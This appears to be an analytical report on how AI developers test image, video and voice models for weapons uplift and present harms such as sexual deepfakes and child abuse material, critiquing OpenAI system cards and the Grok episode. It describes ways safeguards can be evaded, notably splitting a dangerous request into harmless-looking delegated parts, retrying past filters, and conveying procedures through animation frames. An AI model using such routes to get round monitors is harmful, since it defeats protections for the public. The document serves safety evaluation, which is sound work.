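Search tools complicate the comparison further. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image scored 1074 for infographic accuracy when it worked unaided, and 1114 when it could reason first and search the web for text and images. The gap is small but larger than the stated margins of error of 12 and 14 points. If testers did not give the language model the same search tools, the image product has an ability that the language model's results don't cover.

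Relying on the language model's results is safer for some risk categories than for others. Images add almost nothing to an attempt to break into a network or automate AI research, so it is reasonable to use the language model's results for the image generator in those categories. Images are more likely to help with biological and chemical work, because part of that work is handling equipment. They can also deceive people in ways that text cannot, so a low score for written manipulation is weak evidence that a generator of realistic photographs poses little manipulation risk.

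A direct check in biology could be inexpensive. Testers could give the same questions to the language model and the image generator, then ask experts whether the images add anything usable to the text. A developer that found no difference could cite that result in the card instead of asking readers to assume it. Testers would need to repeat the check when the generator became noticeably better at diagrams.

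### Voice models that delegate

When a voice model delegates to a stronger language model, the stronger model runs during the conversation, so the developer can rely on its safeguards as well as its test results. OpenAI relies partly on each in its GPT-Live card of July 2026. The card cites the Safety Advisory Group's finding that the voice models could not plausibly be High without delegation, and adds reasons that differ by category.

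OpenAI skipped the tests for AI self-improvement because the voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several evaluations of intelligence. This use of another model's results is reasonable because the High threshold concerns the work of a research engineer, and a model that is worse at reasoning and cannot run code should be a worse engineer. Even if a voice model delegates research to another model, the two together are unlikely to be much better at it than the other model alone. However, OpenAI does not name the intelligence evaluations or repeat GPT-5.5's self-improvement results, so readers have to find the results that support the argument in another card.

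For cyberattacks, OpenAI points out that the voice models cannot execute code and have no broad access to tools except through the models they delegate to. It promises to reassess the cyber safeguards before enabling more tools. This inability argument, based on the system's design, is convincing for the voice model alone but less informative about the product. By September, OpenAI was describing how GPT-Live could delegate "deeper reasoning and actions" in Codex, its coding tool, so a caller can ask the voice model for code and have another model write it.

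OpenAI says that when the voice models delegate work to a stronger model, that model's safeguards still apply, in both biology and cyber. This suggests that the stronger model might be dangerous without them. The advisory group's low finding covers the voice models without delegation, so readers can infer little from it about what a caller could obtain. OpenAI did run the card's ordinary safety tests with delegation switched on, to match what users get.

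The safeguards would have to work as well on requests relayed by the voice model as on those a user types, and they may not. If a caller splits a dangerous question into parts that look harmless, and the voice model delegates each part separately, the stronger model may never receive the whole question and so be unable to refuse it. OpenAI does not specify how much of the conversation is sent with each delegated request.

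ChatGPT also has automated monitors that check what the caller and the model say during the conversation and can interrupt the answer or end the call. OpenAI can also act against the accounts of people who misuse the product. The monitors might notice a pattern that the stronger model misses. OpenAI describes the safeguards as "designed to be on par" with those for text, but that is a design goal, and the Preparedness section contains no measurement of how well the layers work together. The red-teaming topics that OpenAI names include impersonation, self-harm, emotional reliance and scams, but not weapons or hacking.

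Tests of OpenAI's ordinary content rules give a little evidence about whether safe behaviour carries over to speech. OpenAI wrote difficult prompts from its policies, converted them to audio and found that both voice models did at least as well as their predecessors in every category. It also used prompts from real conversations that the earlier models had handled badly. The results on these were mostly as good or better, but GPT-Live-1's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that the results on the written prompts show that safety training carries over for clear, deliberately constructed risks, but may not predict behaviour in real use. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users are persistent. Someone seeking help with a weapon would probably behave more like those users than like the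 ones imagined in the written prompts.

The model behind the voice also changes over time. In *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI promises to keep updating the background model as it releases new ones. If a model like Astra, for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability, took over the background work, a failure in the relay would be much more dangerous than with GPT-5.5, even though OpenAI could still truthfully write that delegated work receives its safeguards.

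### GPT-Live-1.1 and outside agents

OpenAI replaced both voice models in October 2026 with GPT-Live-1.1 and a lighter version called Quip. The main conclusion about catastrophic risk seems unchanged. *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, an article on the Belarusian technology site kv.by, reports that neither model showed a significant threat in biological weapons, cyberattack or AI self-improvement. In the ordinary safety results, the new models mostly matched their predecessors but did worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. These results concern the models' behaviour rather than their dangerous abilities, but they show that safe behaviour can weaken between two versions of the same product, a smaller step than from a text model to a voice model.

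Outside developers choose the model behind GPT-Live-1.1 and can also connect their own AI agent, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The background model or agent can search for information or operate other software while the conversation continues, for example to track a parcel for a customer on the phone. GPT-Live-1.1 cannot take images or video directly, so a developer who wants the product to interpret a photograph has to connect another model.

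When a developer connects its own agent, there may be no safeguards to inherit. The delegated work gets whatever protection that agent has, which OpenAI may know nothing about. It is unclear whether the July promise to reassess cyber safeguards before enabling additional tools applies here. Read narrowly, the promise covers only tools that the voice model itself uses, which excludes an outside agent. But it was presumably meant to catch changes that let a caller do more by voice, and connecting an agent does that.

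In OpenAI's defence, anyone who has a dangerous agent can already type instructions to it, so a voice would add very little to its usefulness for making a weapon or breaking into a network. OpenAI also cannot test every agent its customers might build. For these products, the relevant finding is the one about the voice model without delegation, because OpenAI supplies only the voice. In ChatGPT, OpenAI also supplies the stronger model, so it should assess the two together there.

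That defence is weaker when the agent talks to someone other than its owner. An agent that could previously only send text can now call a stranger and respond naturally when interrupted. A written test of the language model behind it would not measure how persuasive the agent is on the phone.

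## Put the harms these models already cause first

Some researchers and child-safety groups want developers to test for the harms these models already cause, such as sexual deepfakes (faked sexual images of real people), child sexual abuse material, voice fraud and impersonation. A fraudster cloning a voice or a teenager using an image editor to undress a classmate in a photograph needs no scientific knowledge from the model. A stronger version of this view holds that system cards should give their space to these harms because tests for catastrophic risk draw attention away from them. There is good evidence for testing for existing harms, but much less for the stronger view.

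### The shortage of tests for pictures and sound

In 2023 hardly anyone could measure such harms outside text. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to that October. Three quarters tested text, four tested audio and none tested video. These counts are old, but the explanation for them is still useful. Researchers had focused on text because people adopted text systems first, not because anyone had concluded that audio and video were safer.

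Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected some harms to be worse in other media than in text. Violent or sexual material shocks people more in a picture, and a harmless caption and a harmless photograph can amount to harassment when combined. They also argued that developers need to go beyond testing a model's abilities and study how people respond to its output and how society is affected when that output spreads. For example, a test might show that a model can make a false news clip, but whether viewers believe the clip depends partly on how the product labels it.

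*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a principle for putting present harm first. It concentrates on "active, measurable, harmful impacts" that people have already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods. Its categories apply to images, video and audio as well as text, and include intimate pictures or recordings made without consent. Starting from documented harm lets developers check a test against real cases, which they can't do for a catastrophe that has never happened.

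Child-safety groups have a simpler reason, which is that children are already being hurt. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) calls on companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release. The charity's chief executive, Kerry Smith, wants new tools built "with safety in mind from the offset", and the government to step in if companies don't do it themselves.

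Developers can put these harms first without dropping other tests. Weidinger and colleagues even use harmful biological information as an example of a risk to study in three ways: whether a model produces it, how easily people can apply it, and how a resulting hazard might spread.

### How much harm there is

The best counts are of child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), based in Britain, finds this material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) puts videos alone at 3,440, a rise of 26,362 per cent, which implies only 13 videos in 2024. If the IWF counted in the same way in both years, the number of still images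 fell in 2025, from about 7,000 to about 4,600.

The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 illegal still images in the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. This comparison overstates the growth because 2025 was a low year, but the six-month total still came close to the total for all of 2024.

Metronieuws' *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026) reports growth that came entirely from category C, the least severe of three categories, which covers nudity and sexualised poses. This suggests that severity is not growing, although the article presents the figures as a sign that it is. Category C's share of images rose from 62 to 88 per cent. Analysts put 350 images in the most severe category and 403 in the middle one, together slightly fewer than in an average half of 2025. A mainstream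 image editor with weak filters could produce many category C images. All these figures depend partly on where the analysts looked, since they count only the images the IWF found.

Reports from children also increased. Under-18s in Britain can ask a helpline called Report Remove to take down sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 contained illegal material. "Fake" includes ordinary photo editing, so some cases may not have involved AI.

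Voice fraud is much harder to count than image abuse. An analyst can examine an image found online, but a phone call may leave no recording, and the victim may never learn that the voice was synthetic. The numerical evidence for putting present harms first is therefore mostly about images, though it would be odd to conclude that cloned voices do little damage.

### Grok in January 2026

xAI's chatbot Grok had a public account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter a photograph and it would post the result. In late December 2025 they began asking it in large numbers to undress women and children. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported for the New York Times.

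Estimates of how many were sexual depend on the definition. The Times ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which would make about three million in total. Its count included men and children, and its definition covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of a separate set of more than 20,000 images.

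The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty.

xAI could have discovered the problem before release with very little work. Users only had to upload a picture and ask Grok to remove the clothes, as Fedorczyk, in *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?*, explains, so a few dozen photographs of consenting adults would have been enough for a test. But discovery was probably not the main difficulty. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, drew attention to the feature himself when he posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. A published test result would have helped mainly by making it harder for the company to release the feature without explaining why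 it had so few safeguards.

The test would also have had to cover every version of the product. X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January and later stopped Grok's public account from showing real people in revealing clothing. But when the Times published its estimates, users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website. No test of the model alone could have predicted the scale. Imran Ahmed, head of the Center, said earlier "nudifying" tools lacked Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". This supports Weidinger and colleagues' argument for studying a model in its setting.

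OpenAI's definition of severe harm would not cover the Grok images, however many there were, because it includes only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A company that tested its image models only for catastrophic risk could miss the most widespread harm they cause. Developers need a separate reason to test for that harm, and most large developers already have one in their content rules.

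### The Sora 2 card

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is close to what this view recommends. It covers a model that generates video with sound, and it has no section on catastrophic risk. OpenAI discusses sexual content, violence, the use of people's likenesses, deception and the safety of children and teenagers. It blocked users from generating real people, except those who had agreed through a feature called cameo, and from asking for public figures in a text prompt.

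To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts from red-teaming, ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, one without the usual training to refuse, and graded the resulting videos. It then measured the share of unsafe videos that the filters blocked, which it calls "not_unsafe", and the share of harmless videos that they let through, which it calls "not_overrefuse". Both measures are needed because a filter that blocked every video would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second.

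| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed | Unsafe videos missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 40 |
| Adult sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 16 |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 3 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 49 |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% | 45 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 32 |

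The filters were strictest on self-harm, where they also blocked more harmless videos than in any other category. They did better on sexual content when it used a real person's likeness, which is sensible because those videos have a victim.

These percentages measure how the filters perform under attack. To estimate how much unsafe video reaches the public, readers would also need to know how often users ask for such videos and how often the released model makes them. OpenAI blocks some prompts before Sora 2 generates anything, and the scores seem to cover only the check on finished videos, so real protection may be better than the table suggests. But users can retry, and if every attempt produced a violent video and the filter's mistakes were independent, a user would have about an even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts. In practice, a filter that catches one video will probably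 catch similar ones, and OpenAI may penalise the account.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty in the scores. Each failure in a category also counts the same, whether the video shows a fist fight or a beheading.

The larger problem is that the table has no score for child sexual abuse material, fraud or impersonation, though OpenAI's rules forbid all three and the card discusses each of them. Part of the reason may be that generating abuse material to test a filter could itself be a crime. But OpenAI could have reported how many such requests its prompt filters stop, since that test doesn't require making a video. Fraud is difficult because a video of a man asking his mother for money may look innocent, and OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers can't easily detect deception that depends on context. It relies partly on watermarks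 and metadata instead, but doesn't measure whether they prevent deception.

OpenAI also gives no reason for omitting catastrophic risk from the Sora 2 card, whereas the first Sora card included an argument that readers could examine. Within weeks of Sora 2's release, outside researchers showed that it could answer expert science questions. The card is only six pages long, so OpenAI could have added a paragraph on the subject without cutting anything else.

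### How image specialists document their models

Companies that mainly make image or video models give some idea of how developers approach safety without the long list of tests run on language models. Much of their published safety work follows guidance from the child-safety charity Thorn. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) includes templates for assessing a model and for writing the child-safety section of a model card. Thorn lists eleven companies that committed to its principles, including OpenAI, Google and the image developer Stability AI. Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, two prominent makers of image generators, are not on the list, though they may still test their models.

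Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* promises a child-safety section in the company's model cards. The company also says it will assess models for their potential to generate abuse material before hosting them, working with law enforcement where possible so that the tests are legal. It has promised yearly transparency reports, starting in 2025. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes how the video developer follows Thorn's principles across the company, beginning with removing risks from training data.

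These commitments cover one of the worst present harms, but promising to test a model doesn't show how it performs. Stability AI has also released image models that anyone can download. Unlike users of OpenAI's video service, people who run these models at home can switch off the filters or retrain the model. A score like those in the Sora 2 table would therefore mean little. Readers would need to know what the model can generate without filters and how much retraining it takes to make it produce abuse material.

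### Whether catastrophic tests crowd out the rest

Critics of the stronger version of the view usually reply that a developer can do both kinds of test. That is true in principle, but staff, money and time before a release are limited, so this reply also needs evidence.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, along with 248 later sources, most of them independent. It scored each from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and "sensitive content", which covers hate speech and violent or offensive imagery. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and independent evaluations 2.64. The gap is partly due to the method, because independent studies were included only if they evaluated one of these impacts. Still, the developers' average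 is below the score for giving any concrete result.

Reporting on bias and environmental impact also declined over time. The fall in environmental reporting began in late 2023, about when OpenAI published its first framework for catastrophic risk. That timing is consistent with crowding out, but the developers whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons. One called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies don't want to look bad, and another said that the political climate had led their company to play down bias. A third described designing new evaluations as "incredibly time consuming". One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

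Sensitive content, the category closest to sexual deepfakes, was the best reported on average. One interviewee called it "heavily prioritized", especially at OpenAI and Anthropic, and another explained that companies worry about their reputations. Google and OpenAI, which have large programmes for catastrophic risk, averaged 2.0 and 1.29 in this category, while Stability AI, a specialist, averaged 0.38. This suggests that catastrophic-risk tests are not crowding out work on sensitive content, though the comparison is rough. Google and OpenAI are much bigger, and some of Stability AI's models may predate its promise of a child-safety section.

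OpenAI's image and video cards suggest the same thing. When OpenAI tested image generation in GPT-4o, human testers supplied far more examples of erotic content than of instructions for illicit activities. OpenAI cited no tests in the first Sora card for the categories it excluded, so dropping the passage about them from the next card can't have freed much staff time, and it doesn't explain the missing scores for fraud and child abuse material.

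The two kinds of test also need different experts, such as biologists to judge laboratory protocols and child-safety specialists to help with filters for sexual images. Both still compete for the engineers who build automated tests and for managers' attention as a launch approaches, probably most fiercely at small organisations. One non-profit developer told Reuel and colleagues that it lacked the research staff for social-impact evaluation, and such a developer might well have to choose between the two kinds of test. But the study included interviews with only ten people and left out biosecurity tests, so it can't show how any company divides its time between them.

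This view is right for a small company with a video generator, which should test for sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and impersonation before running a full set of catastrophic-risk tests. But it doesn't justify a large laboratory skipping a short science test, which would take a tiny fraction of the effort OpenAI put into thousands of prompts for Sora 2. A laboratory that wanted to do more about present harm could start by filling in the scores missing from that table.

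## Testing image generators for biological, chemical and cyber help

An image generator needs scientific knowledge to make a picture that helps someone produce a weapon, which it doesn't need to make a sexual deepfake. Whether developers should test for this depends first on whether a picture can give that kind of help. Most of the published evidence comes from OpenAI, which has examined the pictures themselves for at least three models, using a different method each time. In 2023 it concluded that the pictures were too inaccurate to be useful, but in 2026 an expert it consulted thought that some were accurate enough.

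### DALL·E 3 and inaccurate pictures

OpenAI published the *DALL·E 3 System Card* in October 2023, two months before its first framework for catastrophic risk. Red-teamers had asked the generator for diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found "minimal risk", reasoning that the pictures were inaccurate, the system refused some requests, and an attacker would still need hard-to-get materials and equipment.

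The inaccuracy is the most informative of these. The card shows two scientifically wrong images, a cutaway drawing of a chemical munition and a picture of a nerve agent's molecule. Red-teamers found errors in every science they tried (chemistry, biology and physics), and OpenAI called the model "unfit and incapable for such uses". This was better evidence than OpenAI offered for Sora fourteen months later, when it dismissed the same category by argument alone.

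The fault probably lay more in DALL·E 3's drawing than in the knowledge available to the system. In ChatGPT, GPT-4 expanded a user's vague request into a detailed prompt for DALL·E 3. GPT-4 had substantial chemistry knowledge, but DALL·E 3 could not turn it into a correct diagram. A finding like this will stop holding once image generators get better at diagrams and small text.

When a safeguard makes the system refuse a request, testers can't learn whether the picture would have been correct. The red-teamers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, which had different protections. OpenAI does not report how many weapons requests either version refused, so readers can't tell how often the model failed and how often a safeguard stopped it. OpenAI's later framework avoids this problem by calling for tests on a version that almost never refuses.

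The point about materials is true, but it applies to every AI model. OpenAI took it from its GPT-4 card, which described information as one "ingredient" of a weapon among several. The point lowers the estimated chance of an attack, but it doesn't show that an image generator is safer than the language models OpenAI now treats as dangerous in biology.

The red-teamers came closer to measuring uplift when they tried to make convincing official documents with DALL·E 3. They found its ability limited and concluded that other applications were still more effective. The card contains no similar comparison for weapons, such as between DALL·E 3's images and a textbook diagram. That comparison would have been easy to make, and in 2023 the textbook diagram would surely have helped an attacker more.

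### Infographics and a bioweapons expert

When OpenAI (2025) built an image generator into GPT-4o, it relied on the language model's earlier test results. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, it tested the generated images themselves. The new model could render dense text and, in its thinking mode, search the web before generating an image, so its images could no longer be safely assumed to be as inaccurate as DALL·E 3's.

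Testers wrote prompts for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins (poisons produced by living things). OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. The expert judged that, "in limited cases", the images were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks. In response, OpenAI set its safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology.

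That is weaker than finding that the model had reached High, which would require that it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. An accurate infographic about one task could fall well short of that. But OpenAI held Images 2.0 to roughly the same standard as its main language models. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology while acknowledging in that model's card that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

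The finding is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not specify how detailed the prompts were or whether the model could search the web. The result is more worrying if the tester wrote a vague request and the model supplied the science than if the tester typed in the technical content and the model only laid it out, because a novice could not have written the more detailed prompt. If the model could search, it may have compiled the infographic from public pages, which would save a novice some reading but provide little that the novice could not have found.

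Judging the model by the pictures an expert rates best also overstates what most novices could get from it. Suppose testers produced 40 infographics and the expert found two of them accurate (these numbers are invented). A novice would have 40 equally polished pictures and no easy way to choose, so one picked at random would have a 5 per cent chance of being correct. A novice might do better by checking the pictures against a textbook or asking a language model about them, but most would still choose less reliably than the expert.

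OpenAI also apparently used only one bioweapons expert. For its ordinary content rules, it had an automated grader judge each image ten times and took the consensus. A second expert would have shown whether specialists agree on what counts as "accurate enough", which is more a matter of opinion than whether an image contains nudity.

OpenAI excluded the other two tracked categories, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, based on much the same argument about the system's design as it had made for Sora.

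### The biology monitor

For Images 2.0, OpenAI first adapted its biological safety policy to images. A separate AI model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks every picture that a user uploads for editing or that the generator produces. If it finds a violation, generation stops. Human staff and other models with strong biological knowledge later review conversations for signs of misuse, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it detects a pattern.

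To test the monitor, OpenAI assembled 772 images "that fell into this risk category". It reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its similar systems for text, but gives neither figure. Recall is the share of dangerous images that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are dangerous. If all 772 images were dangerous, the set could measure a recall of 95 per cent, for example, with a margin of error of about one and a half percentage points. But it could not measure precision, because every flag would be correct. OpenAI must therefore have used harmless images as well, either within the 772 or in another set, and their proportion strongly affects the measured precision.

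A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common dangerous images are. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the developers' interface. Suppose, using invented rates, that one image in a million is dangerous, and that the monitor catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags one harmless image in 10,000. In a week it would catch 3,800 dangerous images, miss 200 and block about 400,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. On a test set that was half dangerous images, the same monitor would have a precision above 99.9 per cent. A statement that precision is "comparable" to that of a text system therefore means little unless OpenAI also describes the two test sets.

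### Exam questions answered inside a picture

OpenAI changed its method for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026 in two versions called Sunburst and Flare. It adapted biology and cybersecurity tests that it already used for language models by telling the image model to answer each question with an image containing a visible "scratchpad", with its working, and a final answer. Testers graded only the final answer, using the original test's criteria. According to OpenAI, neither version crossed the High threshold in biology or cyber.

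The scratchpad is there to help the model perform as well as it can. Language models usually do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning first, and an image generator that draws a picture part by part might benefit in the same way. However, the reasoning has to fit legibly on one page, which limits its length. OpenAI could have measured any benefit by running some questions without the scratchpad, but the card reports no such comparison.

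An image generator can get a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer or because it draws the answer badly. A hypothetical model that knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions and draws 80 per cent of its answers legibly would score 48 per cent (0.6 × 0.8), assuming legibility doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. If the warning threshold were 55 per cent, this model would fall below it, but a model with the same knowledge that answered in text would score 60 per cent and exceed it.

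A user who got a smudged answer could ask again. If the smudges were independent, three attempts would give a 99.2 per cent chance of at least one legible answer. The user would then get the right answer to about 59.5 per cent of the questions, which is almost all the questions the model could answer. Smudges may well recur on the same long words, so the true gain would be smaller, but a score from one attempt per question would still underestimate the help available to a user who tries again.

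Testers can separate the two causes by giving the model the correct answers and asking it only to draw them. If 80 per cent came out legible, they could divide 48 by 80 to recover the 60 per cent. The figure would be approximate, because copying a supplied answer may be easier than drawing one while working it out. It would still show whether a low score came from ignorance, which would be reassuring, or from poor lettering, which the next release may fix.

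The choice of questions matters for the same reason, but OpenAI does not name the tests it adapted. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, gives an idea of the options. It lists, among others, a multiple-answer test on virology problems, a test of biorisk knowledge and an open-ended test on laboratory protocols. A model can easily draw a few letters to answer a multiple-answer question. An open-ended answer about a protocol could take several paragraphs, and small errors in the text might change its meaning, so bad lettering would probably lower the score on that test much more.

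The cyber result is less informative than the biology result because written questions can measure what the model knows about security but not whether it could carry out an attack. OpenAI goes further for language models. The contents page of its GPT-5.5 Instant system card includes a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

OpenAI was right to run the cyber questions. In April it had excluded cyber because image models could not create and execute code. By September it was testing cyber, without explaining the change, but it still excluded AI self-improvement for the same reason. The cyber questions measure security knowledge, and OpenAI could have measured knowledge of machine-learning research the same way. The stakes are lower for self-improvement, because a picture of a research idea falls far short of a good engineer's work.

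### Precautions below the threshold

Although Images 2.5 stayed below High in biology, OpenAI kept the safeguards it would apply to a High model, describing this as a precautionary approach, "as done in GPT-Images 2.0". It did not do the same for cyber, where the test result was the same. Something besides the scores must have influenced the biology decision, most likely the expert's finding in April. Images 2.5 produces more accurate infographics with better layouts than its predecessor, so anything useful that the expert saw in April could be more useful by September.

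The monitor is harder to assess in the second card. OpenAI again reports recall and precision comparable to those of its text systems, but it describes the test material only as "an evaluation set of images" and doesn't say how many there were. It also doesn't say whether it reused the 772 images from April or added new ones to reflect the better infographics.

The same card has a table of results for ordinary content rules, but no row for biology. The closest category, "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", had the highest rate of forbidden images getting past all the filters, at 2.86 per cent for Sunburst and 3.27 per cent for Flare, compared with 2.45 per cent for the older model, Images 2.0. It was also the only category in which both new versions did worse than the old one. But these percentages are consistent with 7, 8 and 6 failures in a set of 245 prompts, so the difference is only one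 or two images. OpenAI found no significant difference. The results show that some forbidden images get through, but they are weak evidence of a trend.

### Images 2.6 and moving pictures

OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and its system card focuses at least partly on the model's new animated GIFs. According to Arab 48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI warns in the card that an animation can break the rules through its movement or the order of its frames even when every frame looks acceptable alone. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

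Arab 48 reports a test of the ordinary content rules on 3,077 difficult prompts. The share of outputs that broke the rules and passed the safeguards was 1.72 per cent for the new Sunburst and 2.14 per cent for the new Flare. OpenAI compared the new versions directly with the old ones and found no statistically significant overall difference, although the previous card gave lower figures of 1.09 and 1.41 per cent. Figures from separate cards are a poor basis for comparison. Images 2.0, for example, scored 0.87 per cent in its own card and 1.64 per cent when OpenAI used it as the baseline for Images 2.5.

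Arab 48's account does not mention biology or cyberattacks, but the warning about motion applies to biology too. A series of frames can show the order of steps and how the hands should move, which a single diagram shows poorly. A monitor that judged each frame separately could pass harmless-looking pictures that together showed a whole procedure. The danger is probably modest for now, because a short loop holds little detail and, in Hao AI Lab's tests, video models produced convincing footage of experiments with the physics wrong.

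Developers can now also set how much the model plans before drawing, and according to Mediasat, the medium and high settings suit images with many elements or constraints. Technical infographics fit that description, so a biology test at the low setting could underestimate the model. Another addition lets developers export finished images as SVG, a format that stores a picture as written instructions. Converting a finished picture is a much narrower ability than writing a program, so this feature alone is no reason to raise the estimate of cyber risk, even though SVG files can contain small programs.

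### What each test can detect

The expert's review in April and the exam questions in September measured different things, so their results can both be correct even though they seem to conflict. In April, an expert thought some pictures from the older model could help a novice. In September, a newer model that was better at infographics stayed below High.

| Model | Task | Who or what judged it | Result | Missing from the card |
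|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | Draw diagrams and visual instructions | Red-teamers | Minimal risk | Number of requests, share refused |
| Images 2.0 | Draw images to help a novice, such as infographics | A bioweapons expert | Some accurate enough to potentially help | Number of prompts, share judged accurate |
| Images 2.5 | Answer biology and cyber questions inside an image | The original tests' grading criteria | Below High in both | Names of the tests, number of questions, scores, score that counts as High |

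The exam questions measure average knowledge, so a model that draws a few pictures dangerously well and most pictures badly would get a low score. The expert can find those few pictures during the review, and can also check features specific to images, such as whether the parts of an apparatus are in the right places. In the September test, testers graded only the written answer, so even a useful sketch in the scratchpad would not have raised the score.

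On the other hand, OpenAI can put the same exam questions to every new generator without having to find a bioweapons expert each time. A fixed scoring rule also leaves less room for a favourable reading. The expert's review depends on who the expert is and how hard the testers tried, so if a later expert found fewer accurate pictures, readers would not know whether the difference came from the model or the reviewer.

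OpenAI could have connected the two tests by running both on both models. It still had Images 2.0 in September, when it used that model as the baseline for the ordinary content rules. If Images 2.0 had scored far below High on the exam questions while producing pictures that worried an expert, the exam would have proved a poor warning sign for this kind of risk. If Images 2.5 had gone through the expert review, readers would know whether better infographics meant more help for a novice. On the published evidence, the expert review more directly tests whether pictures can help a novice, but the exam is more reliable. I would not want a developer to rely on either alone, and a card that reported only an exam score should carry little weight on whether pictures can help.

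### What the cards leave out

Without scores, readers cannot tell whether Images 2.5 fell just short of the High threshold in biology or far below it. The next release might reach High if this one was close, whereas the precautions would look like more than the model needed if it was far below. By the STREAM standard, the card's account of its biology and cyber tests lacks the most basic information.

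OpenAI may have security reasons for withholding some details, such as sample questions or the pictures that worried the expert, but publishing the number of questions and a percentage would not help an attacker. The company publishes much more about its language models. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sections on tests for High and Critical biological capability, while the image cards cover the whole subject in a few paragraphs.

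Outside organisations also test the language models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the biosecurity organisation tested several versions of that model before launch, including one without the usual refusals, on three sets of biology questions. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 name no outside organisation that did the same for the image generators. SecureBio's questions could be adapted to the scratchpad method with little change, and an outside score would let readers check OpenAI's conclusion without seeing its internal tests.

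### When a text model already answers

A sceptic could doubt that even accurate pictures matter, because ChatGPT's language models can provide more biological information than its image generator can show. On this view, someone who wants dangerous information would ask for text. This objection was serious by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cyber, and OpenAI treats the August versions that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant the same way.

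Whether the objection succeeds depends on the baseline. In an example with invented numbers, novices attempt a harmless laboratory exercise. With the tools of 2021, 10 per cent succeed, and adding generated pictures raises that to 25 per cent. With a language model that answers freely, 30 per cent succeed, and adding the same pictures raises that to 33 per cent. The pictures therefore add 15 percentage points against the first baseline and 3 against the second.

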